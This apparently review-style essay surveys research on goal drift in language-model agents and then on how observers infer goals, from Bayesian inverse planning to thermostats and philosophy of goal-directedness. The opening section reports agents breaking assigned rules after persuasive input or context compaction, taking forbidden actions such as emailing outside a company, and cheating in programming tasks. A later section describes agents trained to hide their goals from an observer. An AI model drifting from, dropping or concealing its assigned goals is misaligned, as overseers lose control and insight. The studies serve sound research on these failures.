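Menon and colleagues also let agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instruction to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit for the remaining ten steps. The old instruction was gone, but the record of the agents' earlier actions still contained information about it. New messages arguing for profit may also have contributed. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a goal after the instruction is removed if it treats its past behaviour as a guide.

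### When newer input outweighs the goal

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow across 12 consecutive tasks, while comments in the code argued against it. When GPT-5 mini had to favour efficiency over an extra security check and the comments urged security, its violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth task. It rarely broke the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments urged efficiency.

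The rule was in the agent's instructions throughout, and runs without the comments were equally long, so the comments must have caused much of the difference. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted mainly towards security and privacy, while Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy for more useful data. These preferences probably come from training. If so, the assigned goal conflicted with tendencies that summarizing or editing the context could not remove.

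An agent can also keep following an instruction because its earlier responses serve as examples of following it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares instructions to do something in every response with instructions to avoid something. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it obeyed the positive instructions 100% of the time throughout. Each response that included a required label added another example to the context, much as repairing a memory makes a fresh copy of it, while avoiding something added no such example.

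### When the context loses the goal

Long runs eventually fill the context. The software around the agent then usually asks a model to summarize the old text, deletes that text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can delete an instruction altogether.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on rules such as never sending email outside the company. No agent broke a rule that was still in its full context, but 30% did after one compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, the rule survived the summary in 18, and agents broke it in none of those. They broke it in 40% of the other 63. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

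Chen then intervened on one model, GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule in a long context without compaction. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, violations rose to 60%, and when Chen put it back, they fell to zero. This is strong evidence that losing the text caused the violations.

Repeated compaction resembles a Markov chain, because each summary comes from the previous summary and the work done since. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules against cheating in long programming tasks. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. This is a loss of roughly 5% to 7% of the remaining rules per summary after the first. The later figures are less certain, because few runs lasted that long and models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted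 an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

Agents retained the main goal much better than the rules, partly because they could reread their own files and see what they were building. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6% of users' requirements for the product but about 36% of their instructions on how to work. But in the programming tasks, agents that cheated started doing so before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started.

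In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) removed a separate store that held an agent's plan, and the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 1. The test was small and used one game, in which no agent completed a level. The result is also unsurprising, because an agent would be unlikely to follow a plan it couldn't access.

Agents can also lose track of their progress while keeping the goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a set number of items in software projects. Claude Code and Codex CLI completed many tasks with 50 items, but only three of nine tasks in each condition with 100 items. In related tests, other agents often failed by stopping early or submitting the same items again. Software that recorded progress and blocked early stopping raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 31% to 69% in one set-up.

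A long-lasting goal is not always a sign of good planning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to keep a goal after it would have been better to switch, much as people do.

### Telling the explanations apart

The same drift score can come from a lost, outweighed or replaced goal, but experiments on copies of a run could separate them. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts:

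| Experiment | Lost | Outweighed | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the newer input that favours another goal | The agent acts as if it had no assigned goal | It returns to the assigned goal | It keeps pursuing the new goal |
| Restate the assigned goal once | It recovers | It improves, but may drift again under pressure | It changes little |
| Block the agent's usual way of serving the new goal | It shows no consistent aim | It may return to the assigned goal | It finds another way to serve the new goal |
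| Vary the assigned goal between runs and compare late choices that the newer input doesn't affect | The choices carry no information about the assigned goal | They still carry some | They carry none |

The last experiment uses goal information directly. Suppose half the agents in the investment task start with the profit goal and half with the emissions goal. If all of them eventually buy low-emission stocks, those purchases carry no information about which goal each agent started with. But another late choice, unrelated to the messages, might still depend on the starting goal, which would show that the goal had persisted.

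Deleting newer input may not remove its influence, because the agent's own actions can preserve it. To test for this, an experimenter could delete the persuasive messages from one copy of the run and, from another, the record of the agent's actions that drifted from the goal. If only the second copy returns to the original goal, the agent was probably following its own earlier behaviour.

Reminders have had some effect in short conversations. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three smaller models' predicted words differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference for behaviour that fitted the goal. Over eight to ten turns, the difference settled around a steady level instead of growing. For Llama 3.1 8B, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6. Much of the remaining difference could reflect how the two models write.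 The partial improvement suggests that the goal was outweighed rather than replaced, but it doesn't rule out lost information.

Asking an agent to name its goal is another way to check whether it has kept that goal. In the hardest test by Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. But an agent can name the right goal and still fail to act on it, as happened with some of the models that took over drifting runs. The question may also remind the agent of its instructions, so an experimenter should ask it in a separate copy of the run.

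Runs in which the user changes the goal need their own comparison, because an agent that fails to update can appear to be keeping the old goal. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compares these runs with others of the same number of turns, and finds much less deterioration when the goal stays the same. When users replaced one detail of a request, agents often used the new value in the wrong place. These agents received the new goal but applied it incorrectly, so their mistakes are poor evidence that the old goal persists.

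## What can an observer infer about a goal from the traces it leaves?

The experimenters who measured drift in language-model agents knew which goal each agent had received. Someone who watches a stranger, or a fly, has to work backwards from behaviour to the goal. Bayes' rule describes how to do this:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g)

P(g) is the observer's prior for goal g. P(actions | g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way in these surroundings. The observer needs only the odds between two goals to compare them. Each new action multiplies those odds by the ratio of its likelihoods under the two goals.

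### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a walker is equally likely to be heading for a northern or a southern village, through a maze of lanes where the best turn is often unclear. At each junction, the walker turns left with probability 0.6 if heading north and 0.4 if heading south. Seeing one left turn moves an observer's odds from even to 3 to 2 in favor of the northern village. On average, a turn provides only 0.03 bits of information about the destination.

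If the walker is going north, 50 turns will typically include 30 to the left and 20 to the right. Each right turn cancels a left turn, and the remaining ten left turns multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, to about 57.7 to 1. In about 6% of 50-turn walks, the observer would still end up favouring the wrong village by chance. The 50 turns together carry 0.73 bits, about half of 50 times the information in one turn, because later turns partly repeat the evidence from earlier ones.

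The observer can combine evidence from many turns only because the goal lasts. If the walker chose a village afresh before every turn, each turn would still provide 0.03 bits about the current choice but nothing about the next one, and the odds would never get beyond 3 to 2. The inference claim is therefore right about goals that each action reveals only weakly. A goal that actions reveal strongly does not need to last as long, as with the guard whose first turn revealed the instructions.

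The calculation also assumes that, for a given goal, each turn is independent. If the walker chooses a side and keeps to it for five junctions out of habit before choosing again, 50 turns contain only ten independent choices, and the typical odds are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. An observer who counted all 50 turns as separate evidence would be far too confident.

### When the goal can change

Now suppose the walker switches villages with probability p = 0.001 before each turn. The observer has to allow for a switch before using the next piece of evidence. If q is the probability that the walker was going north, it becomes

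q′ = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

which is slightly closer to one half. Near even odds, this step multiplies the logarithm of the odds by about 1 − 2p, the same λ₂ that governs how fast the present village stops predicting the future one. Suppose the observer reaches odds of 57.7 to 1 and then loses sight of the walker. After 347 steps, the goal's mixing time, the odds have fallen below 3 to 1.

Discounting old evidence also helps the observer notice a change. An observer who assumes a fixed goal and has watched 1,000 turns on the way north will typically need another 1,000 turns after a switch to return to even odds. For an observer who allows for switches, the odds before any turn can't exceed (1 − p)/p, or 999 to 1, so about 85 turns are typically enough. But when the goal is fixed, this observer can never become as certain as the first.

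### How people infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason in this way. The name "inverse planning" refers to where the likelihoods come from, which is a model of how an agent would plan its route to each goal. The model agent prefers efficient routes, and a number β sets how reliably it takes them. Baker and colleagues compared four sets of assumptions:

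- **Fixed goal.** The agent heads for one place until it gets there.
- **Changing goals.** After each action, the agent may adopt a new goal, with probability γ.
- **Subgoals.** The agent may visit one other place on the way to its final goal.
- **Latest move only.** The observer ignores everything except the agent's last step. This is the changing-goals model with γ = 1.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens heading for goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was to be the dot's.

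In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path before judging which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw between one and four complete paths, then judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements:

| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
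|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the model that ignores the past did almost as well as the best model, because most paths pointed to the same goal throughout. The two models differed on a few paths. In one, the alien had gone around the wall, whereas an alien heading for goal B would have gone through the gap. Its next move suited goals A and B equally, yet people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the alien then stepped clearly towards B, people switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. People evidently kept the older evidence until stronger evidence contradicted it.

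The best fit in the first experiment had γ = 0.25, which would mean that people expected a new choice of goal about once every four actions. In the second experiment, γ was 0.65. Baker and colleagues read the lower figure as a sign that people expect goals to persist but sometimes change. However, many of the paths included sharp changes of direction, which probably raised both estimates, so the values are a poor guide to how long people expect goals to last in ordinary life.

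The third experiment shows why no single model is enough. Participants became more confident that the agent had a subgoal when the detour was large, and when paths from different starting places passed through the same spot. The changing-goals model interprets each detour as a change of goal and so predicts more changes, whereas a subgoal lets the observer predict the same detour again. However, an observer can overfit any path by adding a subgoal for every small deviation. Bayes' rule guards against this if the prior gives complicated goals a lower probability.

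According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse-planning models can also closely match how people infer beliefs, preferences, costs and habits. But people's judgements can be wrong even when a model matches them. The dots had no goals, and the participants didn't have to decide whether they were watching an agent.

### A prior that expects goals to settle

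Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use a different rule for changing goals. Their switching prior gives a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a change of goal at step t, so a change becomes less likely as the record gets longer. The probability of no change in T steps is

(1/2) × (2/3) × … × (T/(T + 1)) = 1/(T + 1)

If an agent's goal never switches, allowing for switches only slightly lowers the log-probability an observer assigns to its trajectory. The reduction after T steps is at most ln(T + 1), or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. If the observer instead assumed a 25% chance of a switch at every step, the reduction after 100 steps without one would be about 29 nats.

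Allowing for a change of goal can help an observer explain a path much better. In an example from Orseau and colleagues, a triangle in a grid of corridors heads for one coloured balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. They score each explanation by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole path, so a lower score is better. Treating the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.1, because much of the route is a very poor way to reach any single balloon. Treating it as a "device", which reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move, scores 64.5. Treating it as an agent whose goal can switch scores 30.3.

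Without the switching prior, which allows goals to change, the path favours the device over the agent by about 10¹² to 1, but with it the path favours the agent by about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1. An observer who assumes that goals never change can therefore miss that a system has goals at all. The comparison depends on how simple the device is, since a more elaborate one might reproduce the same turns.

### Where the evidence is

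In the maze of lanes, every turn was equally informative. Real routes are rarely like that, and an observer may learn nothing for many steps and then learn the goal in one. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure the longest possible wait as worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take while its path is still the start of a shortest route to at least two goals.

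In one example, airport passengers enter a room and walk to a gate for domestic flights on one side or international flights on the other. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before having to turn toward a gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. Placing one barrier in front of the entrance makes passengers turn immediately, which reduces it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

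Keren and colleagues calculate the worst-case distinctiveness of two goals by imagining two agents, one for each goal, that start together. The agents get a discount for every step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so both still follow shortest routes, but they choose the ones that separate as late as possible. The worst-case distinctiveness is the number of steps they take before they separate.

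Worst-case distinctiveness ignores how likely each goal is and how often agents choose the most ambiguous route. A room can therefore have a high value even if most passengers reveal their gate with their first step. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* extends the approach to environments that the observer can only partly see.

The original version also assumes that agents never make mistakes, but people do. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 200 people steer through small grids to assigned goals. The assumption that people take a shortest route predicted 71% of the moves made by a held-out group of participants. A neural network trained on other participants' moves predicted 84%.

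The team then used the network to redesign 30 grids, making up to 20 changes to each, and recruited another 200 people to try the original and redesigned versions. In the redesigned grids, people with different goals shared fewer moves, and a Bayesian observer who saw only part of each path identified the goal more often. Grids designed on the assumption that people never make mistakes helped less. The redesign made people's commitment to their goals easier to see but did not strengthen it.

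Designers can also change an environment to keep an agent's goal private, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes methods for doing this. Little visible evidence of a goal may therefore reflect the environment's design more than the agent.

### Showing and hiding a goal

Agents can also make their goals easier or harder to infer from their behaviour. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movements, which are what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible movements, which let an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

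Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two cups. The start of a straight reach might have probability 0.5 if the goal is the right-hand cup and 0.4 if it is the left-hand one, so it favors the right-hand cup by only 5 to 4. A reach that swings out to the right is much less likely for either cup, with probabilities of perhaps 0.05 and 0.005, but it favors the right-hand cup by 10 to 1.

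*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that people read a robot's intent better when it exaggerated its movements somewhat beyond what they expected, but became much less confident when it exaggerated too much. If an arm could be reaching for one of two cups, for example, an observer who sees too much exaggeration may start to doubt that it is reaching for either.

Strouse and colleagues trained agents to share or hide their goals without using a model of the observer. An agent called Alice received her usual reward plus β times the information her actions gave about her goal, given her position. (This β weights information and is unrelated to reliable planning.) A positive β rewarded her for showing her goal, and a negative β rewarded her for hiding it.

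In a grid of 25 squares with a goal in each top corner, an agent called Alice shared her goal by moving sideways at once. She hid it by turning as late as possible, which took no extra steps. A second agent, Bob, then had to infer the goal by watching her. He took about 30% longer to reach it when Alice hid it than when she shared it.

In another game, each agent needed a key to open one of two doors. Alice could take the key for her own door or walk further to a master key that opened both. When training rewarded her for hiding her goal, she fetched the master key from about half of her starting positions. Bob then reached the door first or at the same time in far fewer than half the games, compared with nearly all when she took the direct route.

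If Alice's actions had carried no information about her goal, Bob could not have guessed it from them better than chance. When they do carry some, Bob may still be unable to decode it, because mutual information is only an upper limit on what an observer can learn.

### Goals that no record can separate

If every action is as likely under one goal as under another, observing the actions doesn't change the odds between the two goals, however long the record is. For example, someone who always walks to the village square may want the bakery's bread or the company of the people who queue for it. A different situation, such as a day when the bakery is closed, can sometimes distinguish such goals.

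Iqbal and Pearson (2017), in *A Goal-Based Movement Model for Continuous Multi-Agent Tasks*, studied pairs of macaques playing a video game. One monkey steered a ball towards a goal line and the other moved a goalkeeper to block it. From about 7,000 rounds, Iqbal and Pearson inferred where on the screen each monkey was trying to go at each moment, assuming that these targets rarely jump far. Rounds simulated with their model reproduced the main kinds of path in the real game, while two rival models produced only a few of them.

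The ball has a top speed, so once the joystick signal is near its maximum, a target at the edge of the screen and one far beyond it produce almost the same movement. Iqbal and Pearson therefore penalised targets outside the screen. This is sensible, but where the penalty determines the inferred target, the inference rests on the researchers' assumption rather than on the monkeys' behaviour.

An observer is also limited to the goals they have thought of. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, studied rats that chose between two wells of sugar water after smelling an odour. They described each rat's goal by three weights, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand well, and found the weights that best fitted its choices. This procedure produces weights even for simulated rats that choose at random. The evidence that the real rats wanted more sugar sooner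 is that their weights on amount and delay were significantly larger than those of the simulated rats. If the real rats had also cared about anything other than these three features, the fit could not have revealed it.

A deeper problem arises when the observer doesn't know how well the agent pursues its goal. In many inverse-planning models, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's value to the agent and β measures how reliably it picks better actions. Only the product of β and U affects behaviour. Suppose a walker turns left at a simple fork 88% of the time. All of these descriptions fit equally well:

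| Value of left over right | Reliability β | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.88 |

In the last row, the walker would rather go right but tends to pick the worse option. Watching more turns at the fork makes the 88% estimate more precise but doesn't help the observer tell which row is correct. New situations don't help either if the observer puts no limits on the agent's errors, because some pattern of errors will then fit the new behaviour to the old goal. The walker who always reaches the wrong village, and a different one for each intended village, reveals the goal perfectly only to an observer who knows which mistake goes with which goal.

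A reasonable prior would make the systematic contrarian in the last row very unlikely, but ordinary weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Someone who keeps putting off exercise may not care about fitness, or may care a great deal but give too much weight to the next hour's comfort. Kasumba and colleagues simulated agents with this kind of bias towards the present, and their experiments with people suggest one way to separate errors from preferences. They had assigned the goals, so they could learn how people with known goals move. An observer can apply that knowledge to people whose goals are unknown, but has to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue goals of their own.

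### Surroundings that look like goals

Persistence helps an observer accumulate evidence about anything that lasts, whether it is a goal or a steady wind. Suppose a walker in the maze of lanes has no destination but prefers to keep the wind behind them. While the wind blows steadily from one side, they turn left 60% of the time. After 50 turns, an observer who considers only the two villages as destinations will typically arrive at odds of 57.7 to 1 for the northern one.

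If the observer adds the wind to the list of explanations, each turn is as likely under the wind as under the northern village, so no number of turns will distinguish the two. A longer record only makes the southern village less likely. When the wind changes, an observer who uses a switching prior may conclude that the walker has changed their mind. The daily cycle of light could mislead an observer of the fruit flies in the same way.

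The observer needs cases where the wind and the destination would have different effects on the walker's path. They could watch the same walker on a calm day, or compare walkers who are known to be heading for different villages in the same wind. They could also close the lane the walker is about to take, so that the only other way to the northern village is against the wind. A walker who goes against the wind and then resumes the northern route probably has a reason to reach that village, while one who turns to go with the wind probably doesn't.

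## Can lasting information separate goal-directed systems from rocks, gases and rivers?

Lasting information does not separate goal-directed systems from everything else, because rocks and rivers also have it and some agents with goals do not. A steady wind can be mistaken for a destination because it lasts, and many things without goals last far longer than a wind.

### Things that last without a goal

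If someone photographs 1,000 differently shaped pebbles and throws one into a garden, its shape will still show which pebble it was a year later. The shape carries about 10 bits of information, five times as much as a choice among four villages. A sealed gas also keeps its energy, although its molecules soon lose all trace of where they started.

Requiring that lasting information guide later behaviour might exclude a pebble's shape, but it doesn't exclude a river's bed, even though a river has no goal. If someone digs a new channel, the water goes somewhere else, so the bed passes the forward half of the time-direction test. It also passes the backward half, because past floods carved it. The bed can last for centuries, while details such as ripples vanish within seconds.

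### Goals that leave little lasting information

If a taxi driver's destination is equally likely to be any of 64 streets, specifying it takes 6 bits of information. Once a new passenger gets in ten minutes later, the driver's turns no longer carry any information about the previous destination, while a dent in the taxi's door lasts for years. A goal can therefore be short-lived compared with most other facts about an agent, although it must outlast the individual turns made to reach it.

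An agent can also have a goal without showing it. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent, Alice, to hide which top corner of a five-by-five grid she was heading for. If she starts in the middle of the bottom row, her first four moves carry no information about her goal, and the fifth carries 1 bit. In this task she can only delay the evidence, because each goal requires her to reach a different corner.

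A purely reactive controller has no memory. One example is a wheeled toy that always steers towards the brighter side of a room. If someone puts a lamp in one of the four corners, the toy's path can carry up to 2 bits about which corner it is for as long as the lamp stays there, but the toy stores none of this information. If the toy has a goal, then an agent can pursue a lasting goal without keeping any lasting information inside itself.

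### Forgetting the start

Goal-directed systems also have an opposite signature, a loss of information. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that reaches a stadium's car park from anywhere in the city, so its final position doesn't show where it came from. Establishing this takes several trips with different starting points and traffic, since any car can get from one place to another once. Likewise, goals have to vary before anyone can measure information about them.

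The laws of physics are reversible, so when a system loses information about its starting state, that information must end up somewhere else. After a thermostat warms a cold room, for instance, the fuel meter shows a higher reading than if the room had started warm.

Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left. All the gas ends up on the left, wherever its molecules started, as if shrinking were its goal. But the demon's memory now contains a record of where they were. Information about the gas's initial state therefore seems lost only to an observer who leaves the demon out of the system.

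The same applies to a walker who arrives at a village and still remembers which station they set out from. Their position no longer contains that information, but their memory does, so an investigator has to look at the variable that the goal controls instead of the whole agent.

Samengo goes further and argues that any system whose entropy falls can be said to have a goal, because one can always define the goal as the narrow set of states in which the system ends up. This makes goals very common. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, explains why in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. In a machine with three states, A might lead to B, B to C, and C to itself. If ten copies of the machine start in a mixture of all three states, only B and C remain after one step, and only C after two. Whenever two states lead to the same next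 state, the difference between them is lost, and a deterministic machine cannot recover it.

It is normal for a system to lose information about its starting state. If a large machine's rule sent each state to a randomly chosen one, about a third of the states could no longer occur after the first step. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) describes the same loss in any system that reaches an attractor, a state or set of states into which it settles. On its own, this loss is therefore no better a sign of a goal than lasting information is.

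### Combining the two signatures

The two signatures might work better together. A pebble keeps information about everything, and a machine that always runs down to the same state keeps information about nothing. A goal-directed system seems to be selective, because the variable it controls loses information about where it started and keeps information about the goal. This suggests a combined test:

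- Given the goal, the controlled variable's information about its own starting value falls towards zero.
- Its information about the goal stays well above zero for as long as the goal lasts.

A noisy thermostat shows how this works. At each step, the room's temperature X closes 20% of the gap between itself and the setting G, and random draughts add an error with a variance of 1:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.8Xₜ + 0.2G + error

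The setting and the starting temperature vary independently from trial to trial. Each follows a bell curve with a variance of 100, which is a standard deviation of 10 degrees. After n steps, the temperature is

Xₙ = 0.8ⁿX₀ + (1 − 0.8ⁿ)G + accumulated error

where the accumulated error has variance Vₙ = (1 − 0.64ⁿ)/0.36. For variables like these, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance). For someone who knows the setting, the start is the signal and the accumulated error is the noise, so

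I(X₀;Xₙ|G) = ½ log₂[1 + 100 × 0.64ⁿ/Vₙ]

When we ask about the setting instead, the unknown start counts as noise too:

I(G;Xₙ) = ½ log₂[1 + 100(1 − 0.8ⁿ)²/(100 × 0.64ⁿ + Vₙ)]

| Steps | Bits about the start, given the setting | Bits about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.21 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 2.59 |

The temperature at first carries information about the start, but it gradually comes to reflect the dial's setting instead, about which it eventually carries 2.60 bits. The rise in the last column doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the dial held that information from the beginning.

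A goal has to last about as long as the agent needs to act on it, which can be far less than the lifetime of a dent in a door. If someone in the same model turns the dial to a new random setting before every step, the temperature still moves towards each setting. But after the step it is typically 8.6 degrees away, compared with 1.7 degrees in the long run when the setting never changes. The temperature then carries only about a quarter of a bit of information about that step's setting.

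The combined test correctly rejects the pebble, because the pebble's current shape still shows its original shape. It accepts the taxi, because the taxi's position at the end of a ride shows the passenger's address and no longer shows where the passenger got in.

### The ball in the bowl

Suppose someone puts a wide bowl at a random position along a bench, fills it with thick syrup and drops a ball into it at a random point. The ball moves slowly towards the bottom while the bench shakes. If it closes 20% of the remaining distance at each step, and the variances are the same as for the thermostat, every number in the table stays the same. The ball's position loses information about where the ball started and comes to carry 2.6 bits about the position of the bowl, so the ball passes the combined test exactly as well as the thermostat does.

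Hot coffee passes too. Each minute it loses a roughly constant fraction of the difference between its temperature and the room's, so its temperature depends less and less on how hot it was and more on how warm the room is. Ashby uses a cup of coffee as an example of a poor way to send a message. If "hot", "tepid" and "cold" stand for three messages to a prisoner, the prisoner can read the message only if the cup arrives soon.

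Even gases and rivers carry lasting information if the investigator picks the right variable. A molecule's speed soon stops depending on its starting value but continues to depend on the temperature of the gas. Rain that falls anywhere in a valley leaves by the same river mouth, so the water's final position shows which valley it fell in, but not where in the valley.

Ashby had already described this pattern as a general tendency of machines and called it the law of Experience. If many copies of a machine start in different states and all receive the same series of changing inputs, information about the inputs tends to replace information about the starting states. He suggests that this may be partly why boys with very different personalities become more alike after attending the same school. The combined test therefore detects any system that settles under an outside influence, and a goal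 is only one such influence.

### Why more complexity doesn't exclude the ball

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define goal-directed systems by their behaviour. Ernest Nagel proposed two signs. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts to disturbances that threaten to prevent the goal. A marble in a bowl shows both. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, and examines six extra conditions that might solve it:

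| Extra condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | It admits a steel pendulum that hangs above a magnet |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | It excludes the kidneys and muscles that regulate water in the blood, because each responds to the blood separately |
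| Disturbances and restoring forces are independent | It excludes most real regulators, whose corrections match the disturbances |
| They are independent except for the balance that the system's own structure creates | It admits the marble, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
| The causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | It admits a pendulum whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

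The pendulums show that adding complexity to a system without a goal doesn't give it one.

Another response is to accept that a ball rolling into a bowl meets the criterion, and let the observer decide whether to call it goal-directed. Samengo argues that people ascribe goals to a system when doing so is a simple way to predict it and the real source of its order is hidden or too complicated to represent. Few people would say that the ball wants to reach the bottom of the bowl, since gravity explains its motion just as simply. If Maxwell's demon worked only on weekdays, the idea that the gas wants to shrink would predict its behavior less well, and an observer would need a more detailed model.

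This may well explain why people talk about goals, but Bedau has two good objections to making goals depend on human interest. Undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody has taken an interest in, and caring about where a marble ends up doesn't make the marble goal-directed.

### Recovery around obstacles

A more promising test is whether the system can find its way around obstacles. A ridge in the bowl stops the ball, while a walker goes around a fallen tree. This test excludes the ball, but it also excludes some goal-directed systems and includes some that have no goals.

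*Electric field assisted motion of a mercury droplet* describes a drop of mercury in an acid-filled maze. When the researchers applied a voltage between the entrance and the exit, the drop took the shortest path through at about 20 centimetres per second. According to *Artificial chemotaxis in micro/nanomotors*, drops of the alcohol decanol can also solve mazes by following differences in salt concentration. However, a drop in an external gradient moves only while the gradient lasts, and *Droplets* compares its motion to that of a ball rolling down a hill.

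The mercury succeeds because the electric potential falls along the open channels, so the steepest descent leads to the exit. Following a signal can fail when the signal passes through the walls. *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* simulates a cell that moves towards a chemical in a maze with such walls. At some points the signal leads into a dead end, where a cell that followed it exactly could get stuck. Whether a gradient-follower passes the obstacle test can therefore depend on whether the walls block the signal.

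Animals that clearly want something can also fail to get it. *A Detour Task in Four Species of Fishes* recounts an experiment in which dogs and squirrels had to go around a pole to reach a bowl of food. The squirrels went around it immediately, but the dogs typically pulled at the leash, whimpered and ran about, and some fell asleep.

Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, trace detour experiments to the early twentieth century, when L. T. Hobhouse tested dogs that could see their owner through a window but had to use the door to reach them. Hobhouse and Edward Thorndike, who tested chickens and fish, took an animal's success as evidence that more than innate mechanisms controlled its behaviour, since innate mechanisms alone would send it straight towards what it saw.

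Failure on the obstacle test is harder to interpret. *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs* explains that animals find it harder to turn away from a closer goal, and that a transparent barrier can be harder for dogs and cats than an opaque one. A dog presumably doesn't want food less when the food is nearer or easier to see, so the test seems to measure planning and self-control, which an agent can lack while still having a goal.

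### Effects far from the system

A second condition would require a system to steer something far from itself. A walker can meet it by planning a party in another town, but a ball at the bottom of a bowl fails it because the ball affects almost nothing beyond the bowl.

But how far a system's effects reach is a poor guide to whether it has goals. The Moon has no goals, yet it raises tides on Earth from about 384,000 kilometres away. The kidneys and muscles in Bedau's example act entirely inside the body to keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%. If the ball pressed a switch when it reached the bottom, it could ring a bell in another building, but the added wiring wouldn't give it a goal.

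### A setting stored apart

The third condition concerns how the system works. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes a controller with a comparator, which calculates the difference between the system's state and its goal and sends an error signal that triggers a correction. In a thermostat, the dial stores the goal, and someone can change it with a light touch while the heater provides the power. In the bowl, the slope pushes the ball, and no part represents the position of the bottom and compares it with the ball's position.

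This condition gives a better reason than the other two to exclude the ball, and an intervention can test it. If someone disconnects the dial from the heater and then turns the dial, it holds the new setting but the temperature no longer follows. Moving the bowl, by contrast, directly changes the forces on the ball.

The condition still gets some cases wrong. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* also states that genes determine the goals of simple biological systems, and that these goals stay the same throughout an organism's life and across its species. Such an organism may have no dial that an investigator could turn, and its goal would carry no measurable information within the species. The Watt governor is another difficult case. Its weights swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the engine's steam supply and regulates its speed. But the speed it maintains depends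 on the same weights and linkages that do the regulating, so it has no clearly separate setting.

A cup of coffee in a room with a thermostat can pass the test without having a goal. The coffee's final temperature depends on the thermostat's dial, which is separate from the coffee, and if someone warms the coffee slightly, it returns to the same temperature. An investigator could exclude the coffee on the grounds that the thermostat controls the air and the coffee's temperature only follows the air's, but this requires already knowing where the controller ends, which is the boundary problem that Samengo raised.

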